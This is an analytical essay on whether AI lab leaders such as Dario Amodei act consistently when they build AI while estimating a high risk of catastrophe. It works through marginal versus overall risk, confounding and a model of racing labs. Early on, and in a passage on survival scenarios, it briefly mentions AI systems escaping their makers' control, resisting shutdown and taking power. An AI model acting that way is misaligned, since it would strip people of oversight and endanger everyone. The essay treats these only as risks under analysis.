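# Fearing AI catastrophe and building it anyway: judging whether AI leaders are consistent

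## Why a high stated risk does not by itself show inconsistency

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the companies training the most capable AI. At a summit in Washington on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. Anthropic kept building AI models. Fourteen months after the interview, it sold shares to the public and ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

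Others have given risk estimates similar to Amodei's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports his range as 10 to 25 percent. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, has gone as high as 20 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and runs no lab, has said 10 to 20 percent. They worry that someone could use AI to design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid, or that an AI system could escape its makers' control and resist being shut down.

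In September 2026 the gap between such numbers and the companies' conduct became widely debated in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked why companies would race toward a technology that its own builders believe could destroy everyone. Two months later, on the eve of the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement complaining that Anthropic warns of AI systems that improve themselves "yet races to build it first".

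Carrying on with an activity does not by itself show that someone was insincere in giving it a one-in-four chance of ending in disaster. The charge of inconsistency also depends on the chance of disaster if the person stops.

### Overall, action-conditional and marginal risk

The 25 percent is most naturally read as an overall catastrophe probability. This is the unconditional chance a person gives to catastrophe, averaged over everything they and others may do. An action-conditional probability is the chance of catastrophe if a specific actor takes a specific action, for example if Anthropic builds frontier models, or if it stays out. The marginal risk of building is the chance of catastrophe if the lab builds minus the chance if it stays out, so it is negative when building lowers the risk.

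A standard rule, the law of total probability, connects the three. Write C for catastrophe, B for "the lab builds" and N for "the lab stays out". Since the lab must do one or the other,

$$P(C) = P(B)\,P(C \mid B) + P(N)\,P(C \mid N)$$

where $P(C \mid B)$ reads "the probability of C given B". The overall figure is a weighted average of the two action-conditional figures, and the weights are the chances that the lab takes each course. The marginal risk is

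$$M = P(C \mid B) - P(C \mid N).$$

Anyone who knows only the average cannot recover the difference.

Suppose a doctor thinks her patient has a 20 percent chance of dying if she operates and a 40 percent chance if she does not. The patient might still refuse, so she puts the chance that the operation goes ahead at 90 percent. Her overall figure for the patient's death is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22 percent. A relative who hears only that figure, and that she has booked the operating theatre, may well be appalled, even though operating halves the patient's risk of dying.

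Another patient has a milder complaint. He has a 4 percent chance of dying if left alone and a 24 percent chance if she operates, and the operation is again 90 percent likely to go ahead. His overall risk of dying is 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 4, which is also 22 percent.

| | Risk if she operates | Risk if she does not | Overall figure | Marginal risk of operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill patient | 20% | 40% | 22% | −20 points |
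| Mildly ill patient | 24% | 4% | 22% | +20 points |

An operation can be the best chance available to a gravely ill patient and reckless for a mildly ill one, even if the doctor states the same overall risk for both.

People who reason from the overall risk alone usually have in mind a case where it is about the same as the marginal risk. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety admitting to a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. If Boeing drops the new aircraft, passengers keep flying in the old ones, which almost never crash. Nearly the whole 10 percent is therefore marginal risk, and the passengers are right to be horrified. Whether AI resembles the aircraft or the gravely ill patient depends on what rivals and governments would do if the lab stayed out, which cannot be determined from the overall figure.

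In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares AI development to risky surgery for a patient whose severe heart disease will otherwise kill him. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, in which the player could simply put the gun down. His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and 1,400 years if it arrives safely and medicine conquers ageing. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

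Bostrom's argument has the same structure as the doctor's case, since neither assumes a risk-free alternative. But it does not answer the charge against the labs. In his version, the untreated disease is ordinary death, and humanity as a whole makes the choice. A lab that claims to make AI catastrophe less likely must compare the chance of AI catastrophe with and without that lab. Bostrom's argument would allow someone to build AI while fully believing that building it raises that chance.

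### The comparison figure is missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, dislikes discussing p(doom), and the first reason he lists is that "you want action-conditional doom". *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, the forum post that collects his remarks, proposes at least separating the risk if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. One commenter goes further and sees value mostly in estimating the chance of a bad outcome under a particular strategy for reducing the risk.

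With the head of a frontier lab the problem takes a specific form. Such a person is nearly certain that the company will go on building. In the law of total probability P(B) is then close to 1, the second term almost vanishes, and the overall figure is in effect the probability given building. Suppose that a chief executive puts the overall risk at 25 percent and the chance that his company keeps building at 95 percent. Then

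$$0.25 = 0.95 \times P(C \mid B) + 0.05 \times P(C \mid N).$$

A listener who hears "25 percent" learns roughly what the risk is if the company builds, but not what it is if the company stays out, and the marginal risk depends on both. As $P(C \mid N)$, the risk if the company stays out, runs from 0 to 1, the risk given building falls only from about 26 to 21 percent. The marginal risk could therefore be as high as plus 26 points, if building raises the risk from 0 to 26 percent, or as low as minus 79, if building lowers it from 100 to 21 percent.

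The leader must therefore separately estimate how high the risk would be if the lab chose to shut down. That estimate has to start from the world as it is, change only the lab's own choice, and then follow what competitors, customers and officials would do in response. Simply picturing a world where Anthropic has shut down could mislead, because Anthropic might have shut down there after governments banned frontier training, and any extra safety would then come from the ban.

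The comparison also depends on what "staying out" involves. Someone who leaves a lab and campaigns for a slowdown may change the odds more than someone who leaves and retires, so a fair comparison uses the best alternative open to the person. In Channel 4 News' *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Hinton described a choice between working for the company that worries more about safety, in the hope that it gets there first, and deciding "to just try and slow everything down anyway". He favours slowing down. One course in between is pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without halting, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei told CNBC that his company could drive at 200 miles an hour and is choosing something more like 90.

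Whether stopping lowers the risk also depends on how many labs stop. If one lab halts alone, its rivals carry on, but if all the relevant labs halt under an agreement that outsiders can check, nobody is left to build the dangerous system while the agreement holds. A chief executive can therefore believe without contradiction that a unilateral stop would raise the risk and that a joint stop would lower it.

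Amodei has often said that the odds depend on what people do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that he spoke of a "gigantic difference" between how AI will go with little attention to safety and how it will go with an obsession with it. This claim is action-conditional, though it has no numbers, and it compares careful building with careless building. It is a reason for Anthropic to exist only if Anthropic's presence shifts the world toward the careful course. Amodei believes it can. According to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*, he hopes that a safety-obsessed firm's commercial success will set off a "race to the top", Anthropic's name for the claim that a careful competitor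 leads its rivals to copy its safeguards. Building could lower the risk in this way, but the full risk model is needed to judge how large the effect is and whether it outweighs the harm of adding another competitor.

### Sincerity, consistency and justification

Arguments about AI leaders tend to mix three separate questions: whether a leader believes the risk estimate he gives (sincerity), whether someone with his beliefs and aims would act as he does (consistency), and whether he is right to act that way (justification).

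The doctor's case shows that sincerity, consistency and being right to act are separate questions. Suppose she privately thinks her patient would almost certainly recover untreated, but says 40 percent because she earns a fee for each operation. She is insincere, but her conduct is consistent with her real beliefs and aim. Another doctor honestly believes that an operation would make things worse and wants her patient to live, but operates anyway because the theatre is booked. She is sincere and inconsistent. A third believes both the 20 and the 40 percent figures and acts on them, but she has misread the scan or has not asked the patient. She is sincere and consistent, but she still should not operate.

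In 2026, public suspicion fell mostly on whether AI leaders were sincere. Axios noted that many readers took Hubinger's post for calculated fear marketing, weeks before the share sale. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, observes that some accounts treat the builders' alarm as proof that the danger is real, while others treat it as cover for companies that want to slow their enormous spending. There are financial grounds for suspicion, since each of Anthropic's seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR. But a motive to pretend is not evidence that they are pretending, and the companies' formal warnings are not much help either way. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share the concern, but lawyers have good reason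 to list every conceivable danger there, since shareholders may sue over any the company left out.

A leader who wants to prevent catastrophe and believes his company's work makes it less likely is consistent in building AI, whether he puts the overall risk at 5 percent or 50. If he believes the work makes catastrophe more likely, he can no longer give safety as his reason, but he might still be consistent on other grounds. Amodei also hopes that AI will compress a century of medical progress into a decade, and someone could accept extra risk for that. Musk said in July 2025 that he expected AI to turn out well, and that if it did not, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Many people would find that a dreadful reason to build AI, but it is not inconsistent.

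Consistency depends on the marginal risk the leader believes in, whether or not he is right about it. This makes consistency easier to judge than justification. Observers who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on whether a chief executive's conduct fits his stated beliefs. To judge whether his conduct is justified, they must ask whether those beliefs are well founded and whether anyone may impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it.

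To judge a particular leader, an observer should first establish which event the stated risk refers to, over what period, and what it assumes about the company's own plans. The statement omits the risk if the company stayed out, so the observer should work that out next and compare the two. The comparison depends above all on the replacement premise, the claim that if one lab stays out, others will build the same technology at about the same time. A leader who wants to build has a strong incentive to believe this, so the observer should check it independently. The next step is to test for diagnostic conduct, meaning behaviour that is clearly more likely if the stated belief is sincere than if it is a pretext. The observer should choose the tests before examining any company's record, because someone who chooses them afterwards can make almost any record look good or bad. The observer can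 then apply them to OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and finally ask whether a leader who passes was right to build.

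## Reading a leader's statement and asking for the missing numbers

Before anyone can use a leader's percentage to judge his conduct, they need to know four things about it:

- which event it covers
- by when
- whose actions it assumes
- what to compare it with

Two people who expect the same future can state different risks if they define catastrophe differently, because a broader definition gives a higher number. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes extinction from three lesser outcomes. In near-extinction, the population falls drastically over thousands of years. In loss of autonomy, AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. In loss of control, AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The philosophers count everything except mere loss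 of control as humanity failing to survive.

A percentage without a date is just as hard to interpret. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, whereas Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated the risk of extinction at over 10 percent within a decade. If the danger stayed constant, a 10 percent risk per decade would compound to about 65 percent over a century.

An overall figure also contains guesses about what other people will do. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of doom by asking how humanity might survive. The science might prove too hard, so that AI never becomes extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that give it no reason to destroy anyone, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals. Doom requires all four safeguards to fail, so its probability is a product:

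$$P(C) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

where each $s$ is the chance that a safeguard works, given that the ones before it have failed. Suppose someone gives each safeguard a 30 percent chance. The overall figure is then 0.7 multiplied by itself four times, or 24 percent. But one of the safeguards is a worldwide ban. If the same person became certain that no ban was coming, the figure would rise to 34 percent. The 24 percent therefore includes some credit for a ban that the speaker may be doing nothing to bring about, or may even oppose.

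The right comparison for judging a lab is the risk if that lab stayed out, which the overall figure leaves out.

### What four leaders have said

Amodei's best-known statement gives a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly," with no date. Axios had asked about the destruction of humanity, but his phrase could include much less severe outcomes. He also gave a 75 percent chance of a very good future, which leaves no probability for a mixed one, so he was probably speaking loosely. Axios wrote a year later that inside a lab, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. No conclusion should depend on whether such a speaker says 20 percent or 25. It is still fair to take him to mean that the risk is large, and to ask whether he thinks his company adds to it.

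The heads of the other main companies have told the public less. Musk's figure of up to 20 percent has no date or definition. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority but gave no percentage. Hassabis has since said on Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, that the world would be in "uncharted territory" once AI matches people at nearly everything.

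| Leader | Statement | Event and date | Left unsaid about his own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% (Axios, September 2025); 10–25% (Bloomberg, June 2026) | Things going very badly; collapse of civilisation. No date | How likely Anthropic's own AI is to cause it, and how far the risk would change without Anthropic |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% (reported by Axios, September 2025) | "Doom". No date | Whether founding xAI raised or lowered the figure |
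| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Extinction risk should be a global priority (joint statement, May 2023) | Extinction. No date | Any figure, with OpenAI or without it |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The same joint statement; "uncharted territory" (World Economic Forum podcast) | Extinction. No date | Any figure, with Google DeepMind or without it |

According to Axios, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about the doom scenarios although "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". These views are consistent if he thinks the risk would be high if nobody acted, but expects people to act. He would then have two probabilities in mind, based on different assumptions, without having given a number for either.

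Someone close to a lab can also make a conditional claim without giving a number. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects "we" will permanently lose control of superintelligence if "we" build it without more robust alignment, meaning better methods for making AI pursue what people intend. The warning is clear, but "we" could mean OpenAI or the whole field, and whether the warning bears on OpenAI's choice to build depends on which he meant.

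### The airline comparison

In Bloomberg's documentary *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, released on 10 June 2026, Amodei came closer than this to discussing his own company's part in the risk. The interviewer, Emily Chang, reminded him of his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of civilisational collapse and asked whether something Anthropic built might cause it.

He said he hoped not. He attributed the probability to the technology itself, the many countries and companies, and the new companies that would appear "if the void isn't filled". He said Anthropic spends half its effort on reducing the risk, but the risk will never be zero. He asked her to imagine someone founding an airline ten times safer than all the others, and said the founder still could not guarantee that no plane would ever crash.

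Chang had asked about own-system risk, the chance that a lab's own AI causes the catastrophe. Amodei's remark about the void concerns whether the danger would go away if Anthropic did. The claim that it would not is the replacement premise, which needs separate evidence. Even if the premise is true, it shows only that leaving would not help. If Anthropic closed and an equally careful company took its place, the odds of catastrophe would stay the same, so Anthropic's marginal risk would be zero. For building to lower the risk, the replacement must be less careful, or Anthropic must make its rivals more careful than they would otherwise be.

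The airline comparison adds the idea that Anthropic is more careful. But it does so for Anthropic's own planes only, which again is own-system risk. Suppose four labs each have a 6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.94^4 \approx 22\%.$$

Now suppose a fifth lab opens that is ten times safer, with a 0.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it joins the other four, the total risk rises by about half a percentage point. If it pushes one of them out of business, the total falls by about four and a half points, to about 17 percent. These changes are the new lab's marginal risk, while its own-system risk is 0.6 percent in both cases. Both calculations assume that the remaining labs behave as they did before. If they hurry to keep up with the newcomer, the total could be much higher, and if they copy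 its safeguards, it could be lower.

This difference is easy to miss in aviation because a passenger who picks the safer airline avoids the other airlines' crashes. Customers of a safer AI company don't get that protection, because they would suffer with everyone else if a careless company's AI caused a global catastrophe. So the public can use "ten times safer than the others" to judge how much to blame Anthropic if things go wrong, but not to judge whether Anthropic makes that more or less likely.

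Chang answered that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. As an argument that Amodei is inconsistent, this has the same weakness as the Boeing comparison, because a traveller can stay safely at home and Amodei claims there is no such option with AI. The 25 percent is also his estimate of the risk from all labs and countries together, not from Anthropic alone.

Her reply is still a good objection to his airline comparison. A founder who boasts that his airline is ten times safer than the rest hasn't told us whether anyone should fly at all. If a quarter of all flights crashed, governments would ground every airline, including the safest, until somebody found the fault. Chang's remark is therefore a good argument for a joint stop but a poor one for a unilateral stop. It also highlights that the people exposed to the risk from AI never agreed to it.

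Amodei seems to have accepted her point about the size of the risk. *Dario Amodei's full picture*, from the newsletter The AI Corner, reports that he agreed 25 percent is too high and said the goal is to make it much lower, although it runs her remark and his answer together in one quotation. A leader could give that reply whether he thinks his company lowers a dangerously high risk or thinks it is part of the problem and is trying to do better.

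A week later Bloomberg released a longer cut of the conversation, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The transcript site CEOInterviews.AI summarises him as reaffirming his 10 to 25 percent estimate and saying that Anthropic's actions lower the probability more than they raise it. His position depends on this claim about marginal risk, but this is the site's paraphrase, and it doesn't include how large the net reduction is. He also called himself "increasingly optimistic" that humanity will get through, which fits awkwardly with an unchanged estimate.

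### The dice and the comparison with not existing

Amodei set out the claim himself that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems, whether they are willing or obliged to hold a model back, and how societies govern them. He thinks people were fundamentally wrong to imagine building AI as rolling a set of cosmic dice, with a fixed chance of disaster on every throw. The risk can never reach zero, he writes, but the right choices can make it very small.

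If he is right, then his 10 to 25 percent is an average over better and worse choices, and the better ones must be far safer than the average. A little arithmetic shows what follows. He gives no figure for "very small", so take 2 percent as a stand-in, and let $q$ be the chance that people make the right choices and $x$ the risk if they do not. Then

$$0.25 = q \times 0.02 + (1-q) \times x.$$

If right and wrong choices are equally likely, the risk after wrong choices is 48 percent. Since $x$ cannot exceed 100 percent, $q$ cannot exceed about 77 percent, so anyone who believes both figures must think there is at least a 23 percent chance that people choose badly. These beliefs are demanding, and they imply that the choices greatly affect the risk, which is Amodei's point.

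But every builder and every government makes these choices, so his argument still depends on the claim that Anthropic improves them. He writes that if the company acted responsibly it "could reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without it. The risk would fall as other companies adopted its published safety techniques and matched its practices, and as the public learned more about the dangers. He adds that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

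This is much closer to a statement of marginal risk than anything in the documentary. But the comparison is with a world in which Anthropic never existed, which is no longer an option. If the founders had never started the company, they might have stayed at OpenAI, and nobody would have published Anthropic's research in its present form. If the company closed tomorrow, its research would remain available, and its few thousand staff would look for work, many of them at rivals. Anthropic might have lowered the risk by existing for the past five years and still raise it by training its next model. The reverse is also possible.

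Amodei writes in the essay that his company can pull others upward with more force when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". So he accepts that there is an acceleration effect, the extra risk a lab adds by making its rivals move faster, and believes that the good effects outweigh it. He supports this by citing Anthropic's record, which needs its own examination, and his own judgement. He puts no number on either effect in this argument, so a reader cannot tell whether he thinks they nearly cancel out or differ by a factor of ten.

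### What a stop would cause and what it would reveal

Asking a chief executive for the chance of catastrophe if his lab stops could supply the missing number, but the question has two meanings that can have very different answers.

Philosophers illustrate the difference with two sentences about the murder of John F. Kennedy, a pair that goes back to Ernest Adams. "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have" implies that a second assassin was ready, which most people doubt. To judge the first sentence, we accept that Kennedy was shot and suppose we learn that Oswald didn't do it, whereas to judge the second, we imagine what would have happened if Oswald hadn't shot him.

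"If Anthropic stops" has the same ambiguity. It can mean that someone hears on the radio that Anthropic has stopped training frontier models and works out what the world must be like. It can also mean that Anthropic stops with the world as it is now, and the question is what happens next. The difference matters because labs do not stop at random. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so anyone who heard that it had stopped for this reason would learn that its leaders had seen something terrifying. In the Bloomberg documentary, his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the main way she could see AI being banned was if something really went wrong. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who hope for a ban should use AI accidents to bring it about, so they too expect bans to come with bad news.

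A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the answer. Suppose nobody yet knows whether AI will be hard to control or manageable. In either case, the risk would fall by five percentage points if the lab stopped.

| | AI is hard to control (20% likely) | AI is manageable (80% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the lab builds | 60% | 10% |
| Risk if the lab stops | 55% | 5% |
| Chance that the lab stops | 40% | 5% |

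The lab is much more likely to stop if AI is hard to control, because its researchers will see the warning signs. It stops in both kinds of world together with probability 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05, which is 12 percent. Of that 12 percent, 8 points come from the dangerous world. So anyone who learns that the lab has stopped should believe, with probability two in three, that AI is hard to control. Their estimate of the risk is then

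$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 55\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 5\% \approx 38\%.$$

If they learn that the lab is still building, the same calculation gives about 17 percent. Stopping seems to more than double the risk, although in this example it always makes people safer. A chief executive who reasoned this way would keep building because a decision to stop would be a sign of greater danger. He would be making the same mistake as a man who avoids his doctor because people who see doctors tend to be ill.

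A treaty can distort the comparison the other way. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a strong international agreement, under which the lab would certainly stop and the risk would be 5 percent. Without an agreement, the lab stops only 2 percent of the time, and stopping raises the risk from 30 to 32 percent because there is one fewer careful competitor. Most of the cases in which the lab stops are then cases with a treaty, and the average risk across all the cases in which it stops is about 9 percent. Critics who compared 9 with 30 would conclude that the lab should stop at once, even though stopping without a treaty would slightly increase the risk.

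Statisticians call this confounding: some third fact, here the difficulty of controlling AI or the existence of a treaty, affects both the decision and the outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two readings apart. $P(C \mid N)$ is the chance of catastrophe given the news that the lab has stayed out, and $P(C \mid do(N))$ is the chance if someone makes it stay out and leaves everything else that led up to that moment alone. Marginal risk must use the second kind:

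$$M = P(C \mid do(B)) - P(C \mid do(N)).$$

In the first invented case this gives plus five points, which is correct. The law of total probability, however, holds for the news reading, so an observer who uses it to work out the missing figure from an overall percentage gets the news figure. The observer still has to remove the effect of whatever made the lab stop.

Prediction markets have the same problem. In a conditional market, traders bet on an event and get their money back if some condition is not met. For example, a contract could pay a dollar if an AI disaster kills a million people by 2035, with all trades cancelled unless a given lab has stopped by 2028. In the invented case with the warning signs, well-informed traders would push the price of this contract to about 38 cents, and the price of the matching contract for a lab that kept building to about 17. The traders would be right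 to consider what a stop would reveal, but the gap between the prices would not be the effect of stopping. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments choose policies by comparing prices of this kind, and confounding is among the main objections to his plan. Deciding by lottery whether a lab stops would solve the problem, because the stop would then reveal nothing. No one is going to close a frontier lab that way, but an interviewer can ask its chief executive to imagine a similar case.

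### Questions to put to a chief executive

A lab could publish two of the missing figures on one web page: the chance that AI from any source causes a defined catastrophe by a given year, and the chance that the lab's own AI does. It might worry that customers would shun a company that admits to a 3 percent chance of killing a billion people, or that regulators would punish the most candid lab and leave its quieter rivals alone. Labs could reduce this worry by publishing together. Amodei's 25 percent had been public for months by June 2026, when Bloomberg put Anthropic's value at $965 billion, so stating the figure does not seem to have ruined the company.

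The two figures would be a real improvement, but they would not settle whether the lab lowers the risk. Suppose a company says that the overall risk is 12 percent and its own share is 2 points. It is tempting to conclude that without the company the risk would be 10. That is right only if no one takes its place and its rivals carry on unchanged. If a careless company won its customers the figure might be 15, and if its rivals relaxed and took more time it might be 8. A third figure is necessary, and the question has to rule out the misleading kinds of stop. An interviewer could ask:

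1. If your company carries on as planned, what is the chance that AI, whoever builds it, kills more than a billion people or permanently ends human control over the future by 2040?
2. What is the chance that a system your company built is the main cause?
3. Suppose a court dissolves your company next month over an ownership dispute that has nothing to do with safety. Your staff may work wherever they like, and no law or treaty has changed. What is the chance of the same catastrophe now?
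4. Suppose instead that your company stops training frontier models but keeps its safety researchers and its public voice. What is it then?
5. What is it if all the frontier labs stop under an agreement that inspectors can check?
6. What would you have to see to change your mind about whether the court's decision made the world safer or more dangerous?

The ownership dispute serves the same purpose as the lottery: it has no connection with the danger of AI, so the chief executive cannot infer from the closure that something frightening has happened or that a treaty has replaced his company. Subtracting his answer about the court from his answer about carrying on as planned gives the marginal risk he attributes to his company. The question about keeping the safety researchers tests whether his case depends on building frontier models, or whether most of the benefit would remain without those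 models.

Some leaders will say that nobody can put numbers on such things. They may be right, but a leader who has given a percentage for the end of civilisation cannot easily use this excuse to avoid the comparison. An interviewer can then ask for a rougher answer, such as whether the court's decision would raise or lower the risk, and whether it would do so by more than one percentage point or more than five. A leader who believes that his company's survival is one of the best things about the present situation should be able to answer those questions.

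Large surveys have not supplied the missing numbers. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their answers are overall estimates, and most respondents did not run a lab that they could be asked about closing. The closest AI Impacts came to an action-conditional question was asking what speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and they disagreed about whether faster or slower would be better. It did not ask what would happen if a particular lab stopped.

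Amodei's public statements partly answer some of the six questions. He has given a range for the overall risk, but no date. About his own systems, he has expressed a hope and noted that no one can promise zero risk. He thinks Anthropic's existence lowers the risk, but has not said by how much. He calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but has not said how much safer a verified joint stop would be if governments could arrange one.

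The clearest gap is in what would change his mind. He has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But the reason he gives for founding the company is that it could make the world safer than it would be without it. That reason could fail even if safe AI were possible, for instance if the company's success made its rivals hurry. It could also still hold if no one knew how to build AI safely, because a careful lab at the front might be the best hope of persuading the others to wait. A stopping rule that matched his reason would depend on how much safer Anthropic makes the world, and the company would need an estimate of that to apply the rule.

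## Working out whether building lowers the risk

The usual defence of building is that someone less careful would otherwise do it. In its simplest form, this argument compares two probabilities. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) imagine an American government on the verge of building superintelligence. The government sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It fears Chinese military dominance as much as loss of control, so it builds, although it thinks that doing so carries a 10 percent risk to human survival.

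Two numbers are enough for a country that would certainly finish first. An AI company might build and still lose the race. It might also make its rivals hurry, or teach them to be more careful, and all of this belongs in the calculation. The formula below, with every number in it, is this reference's own illustration and not an estimate for any real lab. It has five inputs:

- $s$, the lab's share: the chance that its system is the decisive one, on which the outcome for everyone turns, if the lab builds
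- $c$, the chance of catastrophe if the lab's system is decisive
- $r$, the chance of catastrophe if the lab stays out and its rivals build
- $a$, the acceleration effect, which adds to the risk from rivals
- $h$, the reduction in risk from rivals who copy the lab's safeguards

If the lab builds, its own system is decisive with probability $s$, and otherwise a rival's is. The risk is therefore

$$s\,c + (1-s)(r + a - h).$$

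If the lab stays out, the risk is simply $r$. To compare the two, write $r$ as $s\,r + (1-s)\,r$ and subtract. The marginal risk is

$$M = (1-s)(a-h) - s(r-c),$$

so building lowers the risk when

$$s(r-c) > (1-s)(a-h).$$

The left side is the lab's share multiplied by its care gap. The right side is the net harm the lab does by influencing its rivals, multiplied by the chance that one of them builds the decisive system.

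Suppose the risk is 30 percent if the lab leaves the field to its rivals and 20 percent if its own system is decisive, which has a one-in-four chance of happening. Its presence makes the rivals hurry, which adds 4 points to the risk from them, and they copy enough of its safeguards to take 1 point off. If the lab builds, the risk is

$$0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times (0.30 + 0.04 - 0.01) = 29.75\%.$$

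The lab lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point if the hurry adds 4 points. Raising that figure to 5 points brings the risk if the lab builds to 30.5 percent, which is half a point higher than if it doesn't.

In both cases the lab's chief executive would give his p(doom) as "about 30 percent," even though his company had gone from slightly helpful to slightly harmful. The change came from a single point in the acceleration effect, which nobody can measure that precisely. A leader whose honest estimates looked like these could say that his company makes little difference either way, but he could not confidently say that it makes the world safer.

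### If the rivals might not build

So far the replacement premise has been certain. Let $f$ be the chance that rivals build if the lab stays out, and $d$ the risk if they do not, which is above zero because somebody might still build dangerous AI later or in another way. The risk if the lab stays out is then

$$f\,r + (1-f)\,d.$$

With $d$ at 5 percent and $f$ at 90 percent, the risk if the lab doesn't build is 27.5 percent. The risk if it builds is still 29.75 percent, so in this case building raises the risk by 2.25 points. Most people would say they were sure of something they thought 90 percent likely. Yet with these numbers, a leader who is 90 percent sure that others would build anyway should conclude that his company adds to the danger.

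For building to lower the risk, 0.30$f$ + 0.05(1 − $f$) must be greater than 0.2975, and that is true only if $f$ exceeds 99 percent. The general condition is

$$s(r-c) > (1-s)(a-h) + (1-f)(r-d).$$

Even slight doubt about the replacement premise matters a lot because it is doubt about whether there will be a race at all. The risk is 25 points higher if rivals build than if they don't. The lab's greater care lowers the risk by only 10 points, and only in the quarter of cases where its system is decisive. One percentage point of doubt therefore cancels the lab's quarter-point advantage.

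This calculation assumes that the rivals will certainly build if the lab does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give a reason to think so in *Against racing to AGI*, where they argue that racing makes others more likely to race by convincing them that they must not fall behind. A defender of the lab might reply that whatever holds the rivals back, such as a failure to raise money, would do so whether or not the lab builds, so the lab would sometimes build alone. This hardly changes the answer. With a 20 percent risk in those cases, the overall risk if the lab builds is 28.8 percent, still higher than 27.5, and $f$ must exceed about 98 percent for building to lower the risk.

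### Which inputs matter most

A larger care gap or a larger share makes the case for building much stronger. The table below keeps the acceleration effect at 4 points and the benefit from copying at 1.

| Care gap | Lab's share | Risk if the lab builds | Marginal risk if rivals are certain to build | Chance of rivals building above which the lab lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% | 29.75% | −0.25 points | 99% |
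| 20 points | 25% | 27.25% | −2.75 points | 89% |
| 10 points | 50% | 26.5% | −3.5 points | 86% |
| 20 points | 50% | 21.5% | −8.5 points | 66% |

A leader can therefore doubt the replacement premise quite a lot and still be consistent if he thinks his lab is three times safer than its rivals and has an even chance of building the decisive system. If he thinks his lab is only a little safer, or unlikely to be first, he has to be almost certain of the premise.

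The rows with a larger share are probably too favorable to the lab, because a lab with an even chance of winning is a leading lab, and Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. If a doubled share came with an acceleration effect of 10 points instead of 4, the risk in the third row would be 29.5 percent, and most of the gain would disappear. But the benefit from copying should also grow when a lab leads. Amodei writes that his race to the top works without the lead, but less powerfully.

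If rivals copy so many of a lab's safeguards that $h$ is greater than $a$, building lowers the risk even if the lab has no care gap and no chance of being first, provided the rivals would build anyway. This may be a safety-minded lab's best argument. But the lab would also need to show that rivals copy it because it trains frontier models, and that they would ignore the same safeguards if a research institute published them.

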